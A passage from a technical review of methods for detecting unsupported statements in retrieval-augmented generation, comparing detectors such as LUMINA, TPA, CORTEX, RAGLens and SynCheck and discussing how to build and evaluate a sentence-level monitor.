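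For the memory side, LUMINA applies the logit lens at every layer and follows the token that the model finally ranks first. If $p_l$ is that token's probability at layer $l$, $p_L$ its final probability and $H_l$ the entropy at layer $l$, then

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min(p_l/p_L,\,1)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

The numerator is large when the token reaches its final probability only in the late layers, which the paper interprets as the model adding knowledge from memory. The token's suspicion score is $(\mathcal{I}_t - \mathcal{E}_t)/2$.

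*LUMINA* checks this interpretation by testing four predictions on more than 65,000 tokens from four models. The context score should be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score should be higher without documents than with them, and higher for writing from data records than for summaries. All four predictions held in every model. This is more validation than ReDeEP had, but the tests compare group averages, so they don't show that the score is right for any particular token. With that many tokens, even a small difference is statistically significant. Late settling could also come from attention heads that bring in a passage near the end of the network.

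On HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions about Wikipedia text, LUMINA scored between 0.915 and 0.990 with three generators, while ReDeEP scored between 0.677 and 0.787. LUMINA's gain over simpler signals is less certain. For Llama 2 7B, average token entropy alone scored 0.910, close to LUMINA's 0.915, but entropy scored well below LUMINA for the other two generators.

### Dividing a token's probability among seven sources

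A prediction depends on more than attention and feed-forward layers. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved passages, the answer so far, the current position, the feed-forward layers, the initial embedding and the final normalisation.

They use a version of the logit lens without the normalisation step. Let $\Phi(h)$ be the probability that an intermediate state $h$ gives to the token the model wrote. Each component's contribution is the change in $\Phi$ from just before it to just after it:

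$$\Delta P_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)} = \Phi(h_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)}) - \Phi(h^{(l-1)}), \qquad \Delta P_{\mathrm{ffn}}^{(l)} = \Phi(h^{(l)}) - \Phi(h_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(l)})$$

The initial embedding gets $\Phi(h^{(0)})$, and the final normalisation gets the difference between the last layer's value and the model's actual output. Adding these up cancels the intermediate terms and gives exactly the token's final probability.

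Lu and colleagues divide the attention part further in two steps. They first share each layer's $\Delta P_{\mathrm{att}}$ among its heads, using a softmax over how much each head raises the token's score, and then share each head's portion among the four kinds of text by attention weight. Suppose attention in one layer raises the probability of "3" from 0.10 to 0.50. If one head receives three quarters of that 0.40 increase and has 80% of its attention on the passages, the passages receive 0.24 through that head.

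The total is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the division is correct. For instance, a softmax gives every head a positive share, so even a head that made "3" less likely gets some of the credit. The final normalisation also absorbs the error from leaving that step out of the earlier readings.

A large feed-forward contribution is normal for a word like "of" but more suspicious for a name, so Lu and colleagues average the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech. They train boosted decision trees on the resulting 126 features per answer. One of the most useful features was the passages' contribution to nouns in Llama 2 and Mistral, and their contribution to prepositions in Llama 3 8B. Some signals had opposite meanings in different models. For example, a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals indicated an error in Llama 2 7B but a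 sound answer in Llama 2 13B.

### Is feed-forward memory to blame?

Sun and colleagues attribute errors to late feed-forward layers adding too much parametric knowledge and to the model failing to retain what its attention heads retrieved. Their evidence comes from Llama 2 7B Chat on the RAGTruth training set. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher in responses without errors than in those with errors, while the parametric score of the late layers was higher in responses with errors. The heads most closely linked to errors tended to be copying heads, which reproduce earlier text (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46). A further analysis found that these heads had mostly attended to the passages, but the information was lost afterwards.

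They then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes made sound responses less likely, and did so more than the same changes to other heads and layers. This shows that these components matter for writing a sound response, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the errors in flawed ones. Strengthening the heads and damping the layers during generation did, however, reduce errors somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o.

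Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found something close to the opposite for citations. They had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B write reports from up to 15 documents with a numbered source after each statement. A 70B model judged whether the cited document supported the statement, which it did for 208 of 301 citations from the smaller model and 465 of 572 from the larger. They took four measurements at the digit of each citation:

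- how closely the digit's hidden state matches the source text that a head attends to
- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models appear to use when combining information
- the length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds, $\lVert v_{\mathrm{ffn}} \rVert$, which they call parametric force
- the cosine similarity between $v_{\mathrm{ffn}}$ and the vector that attention adds

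Parametric force was higher at correct citations in both models. Dassen and colleagues suggest that knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers confirmed the information that attention had drawn from the documents.

They also report that the pattern changes with scale. In the 3B model, the attention and feed-forward vectors pointed in more similar directions at correct citations than at wrong ones. In the 8B model, they pointed in less similar directions at correct citations, but only in the features chosen for logistic regression, the most accurate of the three classifiers. With the other two, the 8B model showed the same pattern as the 3B. The evidence for a change with scale is weak, especially since they compare only two models and the 8B sample has only 107 wrong citations.

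A classifier using all four measurements had an AUROC of 0.737 on the 8B model, compared with 0.536 for the same classifier using ReDeEP's two scores and 0.670 for perplexity. Its precision was 0.334, so about two out of three flagged citations were actually correct. Dassen and colleagues say ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, but its published formula covers only the retrieved text, so their baseline may differ from the original.

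The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Sun and colleagues averaged over all the words of an answer, while Dassen and colleagues looked at a single digit that identifies a document and states no fact. The studies also measured different quantities. A feed-forward layer can add a long vector that barely changes the predicted token, or a short one that changes it completely. ReDeEP's score would register only the second.

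Neither quantity measures memory alone. Kuleshova and colleagues found that copying heads appear to activate neurons in the last layer, so a feed-forward layer can be highly active because the model is copying from a passage. When a fact like "1889" is both in the model's memory and in the retrieved passage, we would expect a correct answer to involve strong feed-forward activity. A detector that treats such activity as suspect risks the same false alarms on famous facts as the context contrast.

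The evidence supports ReDeEP's account for Llama 2 on RAGTruth, but not a general rule that strong feed-forward activity means unsupported text. Because TPA's signals reverse between two sizes of the same model, it is safer to fit the direction of each signal on labelled data from the model being monitored.

### Learning directly from hidden states

Another approach is to give a classifier the hidden states themselves and let it find the pattern. *CORTEX* does this with a contrast. An observer model reads the same answer with the passages and without them, and the method subtracts one last-layer state from the other at each token:

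$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The log-likelihood gap reduces the effect of the passages to one number per token, while $\Delta h_i$ keeps it as a vector with thousands of entries. A second feature deals with evidence that reaches a token through the earlier part of the answer, as with a second mention of 3 May. It subtracts the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ pays them:

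$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A small neural network, trained on token labels, turns the two vectors into a suspicion score. Finally, *CORTEX* smooths the scores. Because annotators mark whole spans, it assumes that neighbouring tokens share a label with probability 0.993 and recomputes each score using all the others in the answer, including later ones.

The table shows results on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B as the observer. SAPLMA is an older, simpler detector that classifies ordinary hidden states. Average precision is higher when fewer false alarms rank near the top, and a random ordering would score about 0.05 here.

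| Method | Token AUROC | Token average precision | Answer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.882 | 0.418 | 0.860 |
| RAGLens | 0.908 | 0.458 | 0.881 |
| CORTEX, $\Delta h$ only | 0.907 | 0.473 | 0.885 |
| CORTEX, $\Delta h$ and $c$ | 0.916 | 0.534 | 0.901 |
| CORTEX with smoothing | 0.937 | 0.594 | 0.908 |

Most of CORTEX's lead over RAGLens in token AUROC comes from the smoothing, which any token-level detector could use. The lead in average precision is more solid, since $\Delta h$ and $c$ account for more than half of it.

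RAGLens comes from Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at any token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise. For each feature $k$, RAGLens takes its highest activation anywhere in the answer:

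$$\bar{z}_k = \max_{1 \le t \le T} z_{t,k}$$

The maximum suits the problem of one invented sentence in an otherwise sound answer, which an average would dilute. Xiong and colleagues keep the features that carry the most information about the labels and add up a learned curve for each one:

$$g\big(P(\text{unsupported})\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\bar{z}_j)$$

Here $g$ is the logit function. Because the contributions are additive, a user can see which features raised the score and at which tokens they were active. Features from the middle layers were the most informative. The features are specific to one model, so each new model needs its own autoencoder and detector, though the detector can also score answers that other models wrote.

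The detectors so far leave the model as it is. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, train the generator and the detector together. They attach a small network, the detection head, to a middle layer and have it estimate at each token whether that token is unsupported. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next token and one for detection:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

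The detection loss also updates the generator through small trainable additions to its weights called LoRA adapters. This pushes the generator to represent supported and unsupported text differently. In Llama 2 7B, the AUROC for using middle-layer states to distinguish the two rose from 0.789 to 0.896.

The training data are designed to exclude parametric knowledge. The questions are about facts whose Wikipedia references date from after 23 May 2024, later than the training data of the four models that wrote the answers. About half of the prompts lack the passage needed to answer the question, so the correct response is to decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the tokens of all 18,492 responses, and one person checked 100 of them.

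Joint training also reduced the share of Llama 2 7B's responses with unsupported content from 57.0% to 13.3%. Part of the drop comes from the model declining more often when the passage is missing, but the rate also fell on answerable questions, from 43.0% to 15.5%. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%, so there is much less to gain when a generator's responses are already mostly supported by its passages.

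With Qwen3-4B, RAGognizer had a token AUROC of 0.933 on its own test set and 0.903 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, which it was not trained on. Ridder and colleagues also retrained Lookback Lens with Qwen3-4B as the reader and got 0.854 on RAGTruth and 0.778 on their own data, so its 2024 ratios still work on a newer model. LettuceDetect, a text-only detector trained on RAGTruth, had the best result on that dataset, 0.956, but scored 0.610 on RAGognizer's data.

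Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, use the model's internals to select evidence and a text classifier to detect hallucinations. They start with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output token's score back through the network, layer by layer, until it is divided among all the input tokens. The total score stays constant throughout.

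Much of this relevance falls on function words, so Hu and colleagues keep only the nouns, verbs, names and negations. They average the relevance over these words in one fragment of the answer and take the highest value within each earlier fragment. This produces a graph that connects each answer fragment to the passages or earlier parts of the answer that contributed most to it. Unsupported fragments tend to depend more on earlier parts of the answer, much as Chuang and colleagues supposed. Hu and colleagues then use a fine-tuned version of AlignScore to check whether each fragment fits the text of its sources.

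On RAGTruth, the method's F1 was 76.6% for Llama 2 7B and 81.8% for 13B, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for an earlier method that pools relevance over all tokens. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, here sound answers, so these scores aren't comparable with F1 scores for detecting errors. The graph's contribution is also unclear, because the paper doesn't compare the method with AlignScore applied to the passages without a graph, and results improved as the classifier received more source fragments, up to 15.

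### Which results can be compared

Three of these methods have been compared with ReDeEP on RAGTruth answers from the same generators. Each cell in the table gives the new method's answer-level AUROC, followed by the ReDeEP figure reported with it.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMINA / ReDeEP | 0.765 / 0.727 | 0.857 / 0.806 | 0.745 / 0.750 |
| TPA / ReDeEP | 0.787 / 0.746 | 0.868 / 0.824 | 0.821 / 0.729 |
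| RAGLens / ReDeEP | 0.841 / 0.746 | 0.896 / 0.824 | not reported |

*LUMINA* gives different figures for ReDeEP than the other two papers, which repeat the original figures, so its row can't be ranked against theirs. RAGLens shows the largest gain on the two Llama 2 models. RAGLens and TPA both train a classifier on labelled answers, while LUMINA doesn't.

The simple baselines in this literature need more caution. For both perplexity and average token entropy, Sun and colleagues report the same score for Llama 2 7B as for 13B, to four decimal places, although the two models wrote different answers. This is probably a copying error, and Xiong and colleagues repeat the RAGTruth figures. The reported entropy score is 0.591 for both models. *LUMINA* reran this baseline and reported 0.696 for the 7B model and 0.768 for the 13B. These higher scores remove much of the apparent advantage of reading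 the models' internals.

A second mix-up affects the results on Dolly, a smaller set of answers with accurate context. Most of the values that Lu and colleagues list as ReDeEP's AUROC are its correlation coefficients, and one value for another baseline is negative, which is impossible for an AUROC. Using the AUROCs that Sun and colleagues reported, ReDeEP scores higher than TPA on Llama 2 7B (0.795 against 0.713) and 13B (0.842 against 0.816), but lower on Llama 3 8B (0.735 against 0.761).

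### When each detector can give a score

In their published form, some of these detectors can't serve as monitors because they need the finished answer.

| Detector | Earliest score | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | After a window of eight tokens | Storing attention weights |
| ReDeEP, token version | Each token | Logit lens at the chosen layers |
| ReDeEP, chunk version | End of a chunk | A separate embedding model |
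| LUMINA | Each token | A second run with random documents |
| RAGognizer | Each token | Fine-tuning the generator |
| FACTUM | Each citation digit | Reading the internals at that digit |
| Relevance graph | End of a fragment | Backward calculation for every token |
| CORTEX | Finished answer; each token without smoothing | A second run without passages |
| RAGLens | Finished answer | A trained sparse autoencoder |
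| TPA | Finished answer | Logit lens at every layer, part-of-speech tagging |

TPA needs the complete answer because it averages over all the nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in it. RAGLens could keep a running maximum for each feature as the answer is generated, but Xiong and colleagues trained its classifier on complete answers, and features have had fewer chances to activate in a half-written one.

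Even when a method can score each token as it is generated, its published AUROC may not measure how well it detects errors during generation. ReDeEP and LUMINA average their token scores over the whole answer before evaluation, so their results don't show how well an alarm in the middle of a sentence would work. RAGognizer's token-level figures apply to live use. For CORTEX, the relevant figure is 0.916, without smoothing, because the smoothed figure of 0.937 depends on tokens that the model hasn't written yet.

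## Building a sentence-by-sentence monitor

A monitor needs a score at the end of every sentence, and no single signal from the generator is reliable enough to provide it. SynCheck (Wu et al., 2024) uses a small classifier to combine several such signals with an entailment score.

### Four failures and ten features

Wu and colleagues start from four ways in which a sentence can lose its support, and they choose features for each.

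| Failure | Features |
|---|---|
| Knowledge gap: neither the passages nor the model's memory holds enough to write the sentence | Lowest and mean token probability |
| Unconfident use of knowledge, for instance because retrieval was noisy | Highest and mean token entropy; local intrinsic dimension at layers 15, 16 and 17 |
| Memory overrides the passages | Mean KL divergence with and without passages; number of tokens where it exceeds 3.0 |
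| Misreading: the passages influence the sentence, but it misstates them | Entailment score from AlignScore |

The monitor works through each sentence as follows:

1. The generator writes the sentence token by token. At each token the system records the probability of the chosen token and the entropy.
2. A second run of the same model receives the question and the answer so far, but no passages. At each token the system computes the KL divergence between the two runs.
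3. When the sentence ends, the system takes the hidden state of the last token at three middle layers and estimates the local intrinsic dimension.
4. AlignScore compares the finished sentence with the passages.
5. The classifier turns these numbers into a score, where a higher value means that the sentence is more likely to be supported.

Counting large divergences helps when only one word in a sentence depends on the passages, because the other words can pull the mean divergence close to zero. If the model is almost certain of a token with the passages, a divergence above 3.0 means it gave the token a probability below about 5% without them, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. The "3" in "3 May" had a divergence of 3.32 and would count, while "1889" and "two" would not. The count tends to rise with sentence length. Wu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 3.0. They also give a range of 0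 to 1 for the mean divergence and both entropies, which doesn't follow from the formulas, so anyone rebuilding the monitor would need to check the scaling.

### Local intrinsic dimension

A hidden state in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the states that real text produces fill only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space. Local intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent directions in which these states spread out around a given point. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in $m$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^m$. The distances to the neighbours therefore give an estimate of $m$.

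Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, use this estimate:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T} \ln(r_T/r_j)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest of $T$ neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.3. Four at distances 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give 11.3, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one.

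Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have a higher dimension, reasoning that an invented continuation mixes the patterns of the human-written prompt with those of the model's own text. On the TriviaQA set of trivia questions, the estimate was 9.4 for correct answers and 12.4 for wrong ones. When used to detect wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, the dimension had an average AUROC of 0.737 across four question-answering sets, compared with 0.694 for semantic entropy. However, this result concerns whether answers are correct rather than whether passages support them, since an answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a reference answer, and in two of the four sets the model had no passages to read. Wu and colleagues apply the idea to support from passages, and assume that the dimension also rises when a model mixes the passages with its memory.

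In SynCheck, the neighbours are sentences from the labelled training data. Wu and colleagues print the formula with $T-1$ in the denominator instead of the numerator, which makes the result too small by a factor of $(T-1)^2$. The two examples above would come out as 0.14 and 1.25. With 500 neighbours, the number Yin and colleagues used, the factor is about 249,000. The order of the sentences stays the same as long as $T$ is fixed, but a neural network could effectively ignore a feature that small unless it is rescaled first. The error may be only in the printed formula. The dimension didn't help with summaries or data-to-text writing in preliminary tests, so SynCheck uses only the other seven features for those tasks.

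### The entailment score

SynCheck uses the smaller "base" version of AlignScore to save time. AlignScore's scores are graded, which makes them useful to a classifier. Fadeeva and colleagues found that more than 40% of their claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9, and that the scores matched the actual rate of support with an average error of 0.05. In one of their examples, a passage mentions a ripening period of 10 to 30 days for most chestnuts, and AlignScore gives 0.61 to the answer's claim that this is the best time to harvest them.

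MiniCheck, one of the baselines in Wu and colleagues' tests, does the same job but was trained differently. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together, and then wrote a document that included the pairs. Leaving out one sentence produced a document that nearly, but not fully, supported the claim. The researchers made more examples by deleting sentences from real documents. They trained MiniCheck on about 14,000 examples made in these two ways and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, compared with 4.7 million examples for AlignScore.

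The same paper compared the checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck reached 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Splitting sentences into single facts did not consistently improve accuracy and took two to four times as much computation. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own, such as by changing "Its lifts" to "The Eiffel Tower's lifts", didn't help on this benchmark either. A monitor can therefore pass each sentence to the checker unchanged.

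### Scoring the answer about the tower

Wu and colleagues tried three classifiers: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network with 100 hidden units. A logistic regression on four of the ten features is enough to show how the signals combine. Suppose that training produced these weights:

$$z = -3 + p_{\min} + 0.5\,k + 0.5\,n + 5a, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

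Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest token probability, $k$ the mean KL divergence, $n$ the number of tokens above 3.0 and $a$ the AlignScore. The weights and the feature values in the table are invented.

| Sentence | $p_{\min}$ | $k$ | $n$ | $a$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Its lifts closed on 3 May. | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
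| The repairs cost two million euros. | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The contrast alone would rank the invented cost above the correct year, since the cost has a slightly higher mean divergence. The entailment score reverses the order, because Passage 1 states the year and neither passage gives a cost.

The other features matter most when the checker's score is inconclusive. With an AlignScore of 0.50 and everything else unchanged, the sentence about the lifts would still score 0.74, while the sentence about the cost would score 0.46.

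The contrast features can also do harm. Suppose the model had written "Its lifts closed on 5 May", with a probability of 0.05 for the "5". The passages influence that sentence as strongly as the correct one, so they raise its score. If the checker gave it 0.60 because the wording is nearly identical, the final score would be 0.73. Wu and colleagues included an entailment checker because signals from the generator rarely reveal a misread passage.

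### Six test sets

Three of the test sets are the question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text parts of RAGTruth, with its human labels. The others consist of biographies that the models wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. One set uses people from FActScore, an existing biography benchmark, and another, F-100, uses 100 famous names that ChatGPT proposed. (Gandhi, Mozart and Van Gogh each appear twice on the list.)

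The third biography set, F-100-anti, replaces the evidence with text about someone else. For a biography of Marie Curie, for example, the system might retrieve paragraphs about Usain Bolt and change every "Usain Bolt" to "Marie Curie". If the model then writes about radioactivity, its statements are true but come from memory, and no passage supports them. This directly tests whether a monitor detects memory overriding the passages.

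In the table, each cell gives the figure for Llama 2 7B Chat, followed by the one for Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Test set | Sentences | Unsupported | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,453 / 882 | 9% / 8% | Human annotators |
| Summaries | 692 / 838 | 9% / 13% | Human annotators |
| Data-to-text | 940 / 1,269 | 19% / 17% | Human annotators |
| FActScore biographies | 1,770 / 1,629 | 26% / 17% | Entailment model |
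| F-100 | 405 / 227 | 43% / 21% | Entailment model |
| F-100-anti | 349 / 214 | 46% / 45% | Entailment model |

RAGTruth marks spans of text, which Wu and colleagues convert into sentence labels. They count a sentence as unsupported if it contains a marked span or lies inside one. Read literally, this rule misses a span that begins partway through one sentence and ends partway through the next.

For the biographies, one model splits the text into stand-alone propositions, and an entailment model checks whether the passages support each one. The sentence that contains the largest share of an unsupported proposition's words is then labeled unsupported. In the Eiffel Tower example, the proposition "The repairs to the Eiffel Tower's lifts cost two million euros" would give the third sentence that label. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found the matching generally correct.

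For each RAGTruth task, the classifier trains on that task's training portion. The biography sets have no training portion, so the classifier for the FActScore biographies trains on F-100, and the classifiers for F-100 and F-100-anti train on the FActScore biographies.

### Accuracy, and where the baselines win

The table gives sentence-level AUROC, again with Llama 2 7B Chat first and Mistral 7B Instruct second. The SynCheck figures are for the neural-network version, averaged over three training runs. "Span marker" is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth to mark unsupported text.

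| Test set | SynCheck | AlignScore | MiniCheck | Span marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.833 / 0.887 | 0.772 / 0.875 | 0.788 / 0.824 | 0.734 / 0.641 |
| Summaries | 0.787 / 0.829 | 0.768 / 0.829 | 0.778 / 0.874 | 0.688 / 0.716 |
| Data-to-text | 0.785 / 0.856 | 0.679 / 0.731 | 0.813 / 0.832 | 0.842 / 0.872 |
| FActScore biographies | 0.764 / 0.773 | 0.791 / 0.804 | 0.736 / 0.761 | 0.552 / 0.555 |
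| F-100 | 0.918 / 0.972 | 0.897 / 0.956 | 0.833 / 0.852 | 0.660 / 0.660 |
| F-100-anti | 0.896 / 0.883 | 0.886 / 0.871 | 0.869 / 0.880 | 0.657 / 0.704 |
| Average | 0.831 / 0.867 | 0.799 / 0.844 | 0.803 / 0.837 | 0.689 / 0.691 |

SynCheck has the best average for both models, far above the 0.62 or so for the lowest token probability alone.

A baseline still beats SynCheck in five of the twelve comparisons. The span marker wins on data-to-text for both models, and MiniCheck wins on Mistral's summaries. AlignScore wins on the FActScore biographies for both models, even though SynCheck includes an AlignScore feature. The training set may explain the biography result, because the classifier was trained on only 405 sentences for Llama and 227 for Mistral, all about people so famous that the models could write much of the text from memory.

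Mistral's F-100 figure of 0.972 is based on only about 47 unsupported sentences. The three training runs measure how much the result varies with the classifier's random starting point, but not how much it would change with another hundred people.

GPT-4-Turbo averaged only 0.659 and 0.673, with 0.506 and 0.431 on F-100-anti. The prompt for the biographies asked it to find invented or incorrect parts, so a true fact about Marie Curie wouldn't count even if the passages didn't support it. Marking spans also gives each sentence one of only two scores, which creates many ties and tends to lower AUROC. These results therefore don't show that LLM judges are poor at checking support. In Bouke's later comparison, an LLM judge did better than every other method.

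### Removing features, changing tasks and changing models

Wu and colleagues removed each group of features in turn, and accuracy fell for both models every time. Removing the entailment score had the largest effect. Removing the two contrast features had the second largest, lowering AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03.

They also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others, using Llama 2 7B, and accuracy mostly held up. Classifiers trained on data-to-text or on the FActScore biographies worked well on most other tasks, and classifiers trained on other tasks did well on question answering. This makes the monitor easier to deploy on tasks without labelled examples. Such transfer would be expected if the classifier relies heavily on AlignScore, since an entailment score means the same thing in every task, while typical token probabilities differ between a summary and a restaurant description.

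In another test, SynCheck used Llama 2 7B as the observer model for answers from three other generators. The average AUROC was 0.821 for Llama 2 13B, 0.805 for Llama 2 70B and 0.855 for Mistral 7B. Only the Mistral result can be properly compared with SynCheck using the generator's own signals, which scored 0.867. Using the observer instead lowered the average only slightly, though AUROC on data-to-text dropped from 0.856 to 0.779. AlignScore alone scored 0.844 on the same Mistral answers and beat the observer version on question answering, summaries and the FActScore biographies.

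Uncertainty probably contributes little to the stand-in results. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, leaves uncertainty scores out of its RAGTruth results because a separate model's scores match the original generator's poorly. Wu and colleagues suggest that their other features still separate the sentences when the observer assigns low probability to another model's wording. AlignScore should certainly still separate them, because it depends only on the text.

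### How much the internal signals add

Splitting the test sets by the source of their labels shows where SynCheck's advantage lies. These are averages of the AUROC figures above.

| Method | Human labels | Entailment-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| SynCheck | 0.802 / 0.857 | 0.859 / 0.876 |
| AlignScore | 0.740 / 0.812 | 0.858 / 0.877 |
| MiniCheck | 0.793 / 0.843 | 0.813 / 0.831 |

On the biographies, the nine additional features bring no average gain over AlignScore alone. SynCheck's whole advantage comes from the RAGTruth tasks, and for Mistral nearly all of it comes from data-to-text. Wu and colleagues say AlignScore is weak there because the task requires close checking of locations, ratings and numbers. SynCheck was also trained on thousands of labelled sentences from the same task, while AlignScore had none, so some of SynCheck's gain may come from learning how RAGTruth's annotators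 tend to label.

An entailment model produced the biography labels, so AlignScore may score well on these sets partly because the two models make similar mistakes. The labelling model also appears to be one that *MiniCheck* tested under the name T5-NLI-Mixed, which had a balanced accuracy of 61.0% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore. SynCheck gives the labelling model single propositions, which are easier to judge than full sentences. But even on the one LLM-AggreFact dataset made up of single facts, it scored only 69.0%, compared with 74.3% for AlignScore. The human-labelled results are therefore the better guide, even though RAGTruth's annotators missed some errors.

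On those, SynCheck leads MiniCheck by only 0.009 for Llama and 0.014 for Mistral. The choice of classifier can matter more than this gap. With logistic regression instead of the neural network, SynCheck's average over all six sets falls to 0.819 for Llama and 0.837 for Mistral, the latter below AlignScore's 0.844.

Fadeeva and colleagues provide a check on different data, using Llama 3B Instruct's answers to 76 questions, with most of the support labels supplied by GPT-4o. AlignScore had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.642 for perplexity, the best score based on the model's probabilities. The likelihood of a claim without the passages scored 0.273, far below chance, so the claims the model found likely from memory were mostly the unsupported ones. Reversed, that signal would score 0.727, which supports including a run without passages. But the prompt asked for equal amounts of material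 from the passages and memory, so the answers contained far more remembered claims than usual.

Entailment checkers can be unreliable. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a pair of entailment models on HaluEval, a benchmark of sound and hallucinated answers, with the threshold set to catch about 95% of the hallucinations. The pair wrongly flagged 57% of the sound answers, compared with 7% for a GPT-4 judge. Checkers can also perform much worse on complete answers than on single sentences. On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, Ridder and colleagues got an answer-level AUROC of only 0.631 from a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

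The obvious way to improve SynCheck is to replace AlignScore with a better checker such as MiniCheck, but Wu and colleagues don't report a version that does this. Bouke's results with MiniCheck suggest that the internal signals would then add less. Checkers have also improved since 2024. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that MiniCheck's successor scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact and takes about 200 milliseconds per check, fast enough to run after every sentence. *SIRIN* tested detectors on answers from Qwen3-4B. Classifiers on the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of at most 0.784, while the same model fine-tuned as a judge reached 0.870.

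The internal signals also take time to compute. When Fadeeva and colleagues timed the methods after generation, the run without passages added 1.6 seconds per answer and AlignScore added 0.5. Anyone building a monitor now would do better to start with a strong checker and add the context contrast only if it improves accuracy on labelled sentences from their own system.

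## Testing the monitor and setting its threshold

A classifier trained on labelled answers uses whatever separates the two classes. It might compare the answer with the passages, or it might instead rely on cues to the source document, the task, or the style of the model that wrote the errors. Such shortcuts raise AUROC on a benchmark but fail on live answers. The first step in ruling them out is deciding how to split the data.

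### Keep each source document on one side

Bouke kept all answers based on the same source on one side of the split, and RAGTruth needs the same precaution because it has six responses to each prompt. If 70% of its responses are randomly assigned to training, the chance that none of the other five responses to a test prompt is in the training set is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400.

RAGTruth's official split avoids the problem by keeping all six responses to a prompt together. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) instead made their own split of the official training data in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They describe it as stratified, with 70% for training, but don't mention grouping by source, so their AUROCs of 0.814 to 0.837 may be too high.

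### Compare it with detectors that can't check anything

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, fitted a logistic regression to an observer model's hidden states and got an AUROC of up to 0.894 on RAGTruth's test responses. Ranking the same responses by length alone gives 0.664 overall and 0.712 on question answering. When they compared only responses of similar length, the probe still scored 0.881, so length explains little of its result.

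The task is a stronger shortcut because the share of test responses that contain errors ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks. A detector that scored each response by its task's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the pooled set but do no better than chance within any task. Computing the AUROC within each task and then averaging removes this advantage and lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.859.

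Every comparison should also include perplexity, but its measured performance depends on how the answers were labelled. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined questions answered from memory. Many papers mark an answer to such a question wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. On 200 answers chosen to include many disagreements, human annotators agreed with 40% of this rule's "wrong" labels and 74% of those from a GPT-4o mini judge. Switching from the rule to the judge lowered perplexity's AUROC for one Mistral model from 0.852 to 0.584 on a set of Google search questions. Simple measures of answer length rivalled much more elaborate detectors. Word-overlap labels are sensitive to length, so a detector can score well on them by measuring length.

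### Hide the passages

A detector that checks support should get much worse when it can't see the passages. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, applied this test to probes that use hidden states and logit-lens readings. The model reads a fixed answer instead of writing its own, under three conditions:

- the answer alone
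- the question and the answer
- the question, the retrieved context and the answer

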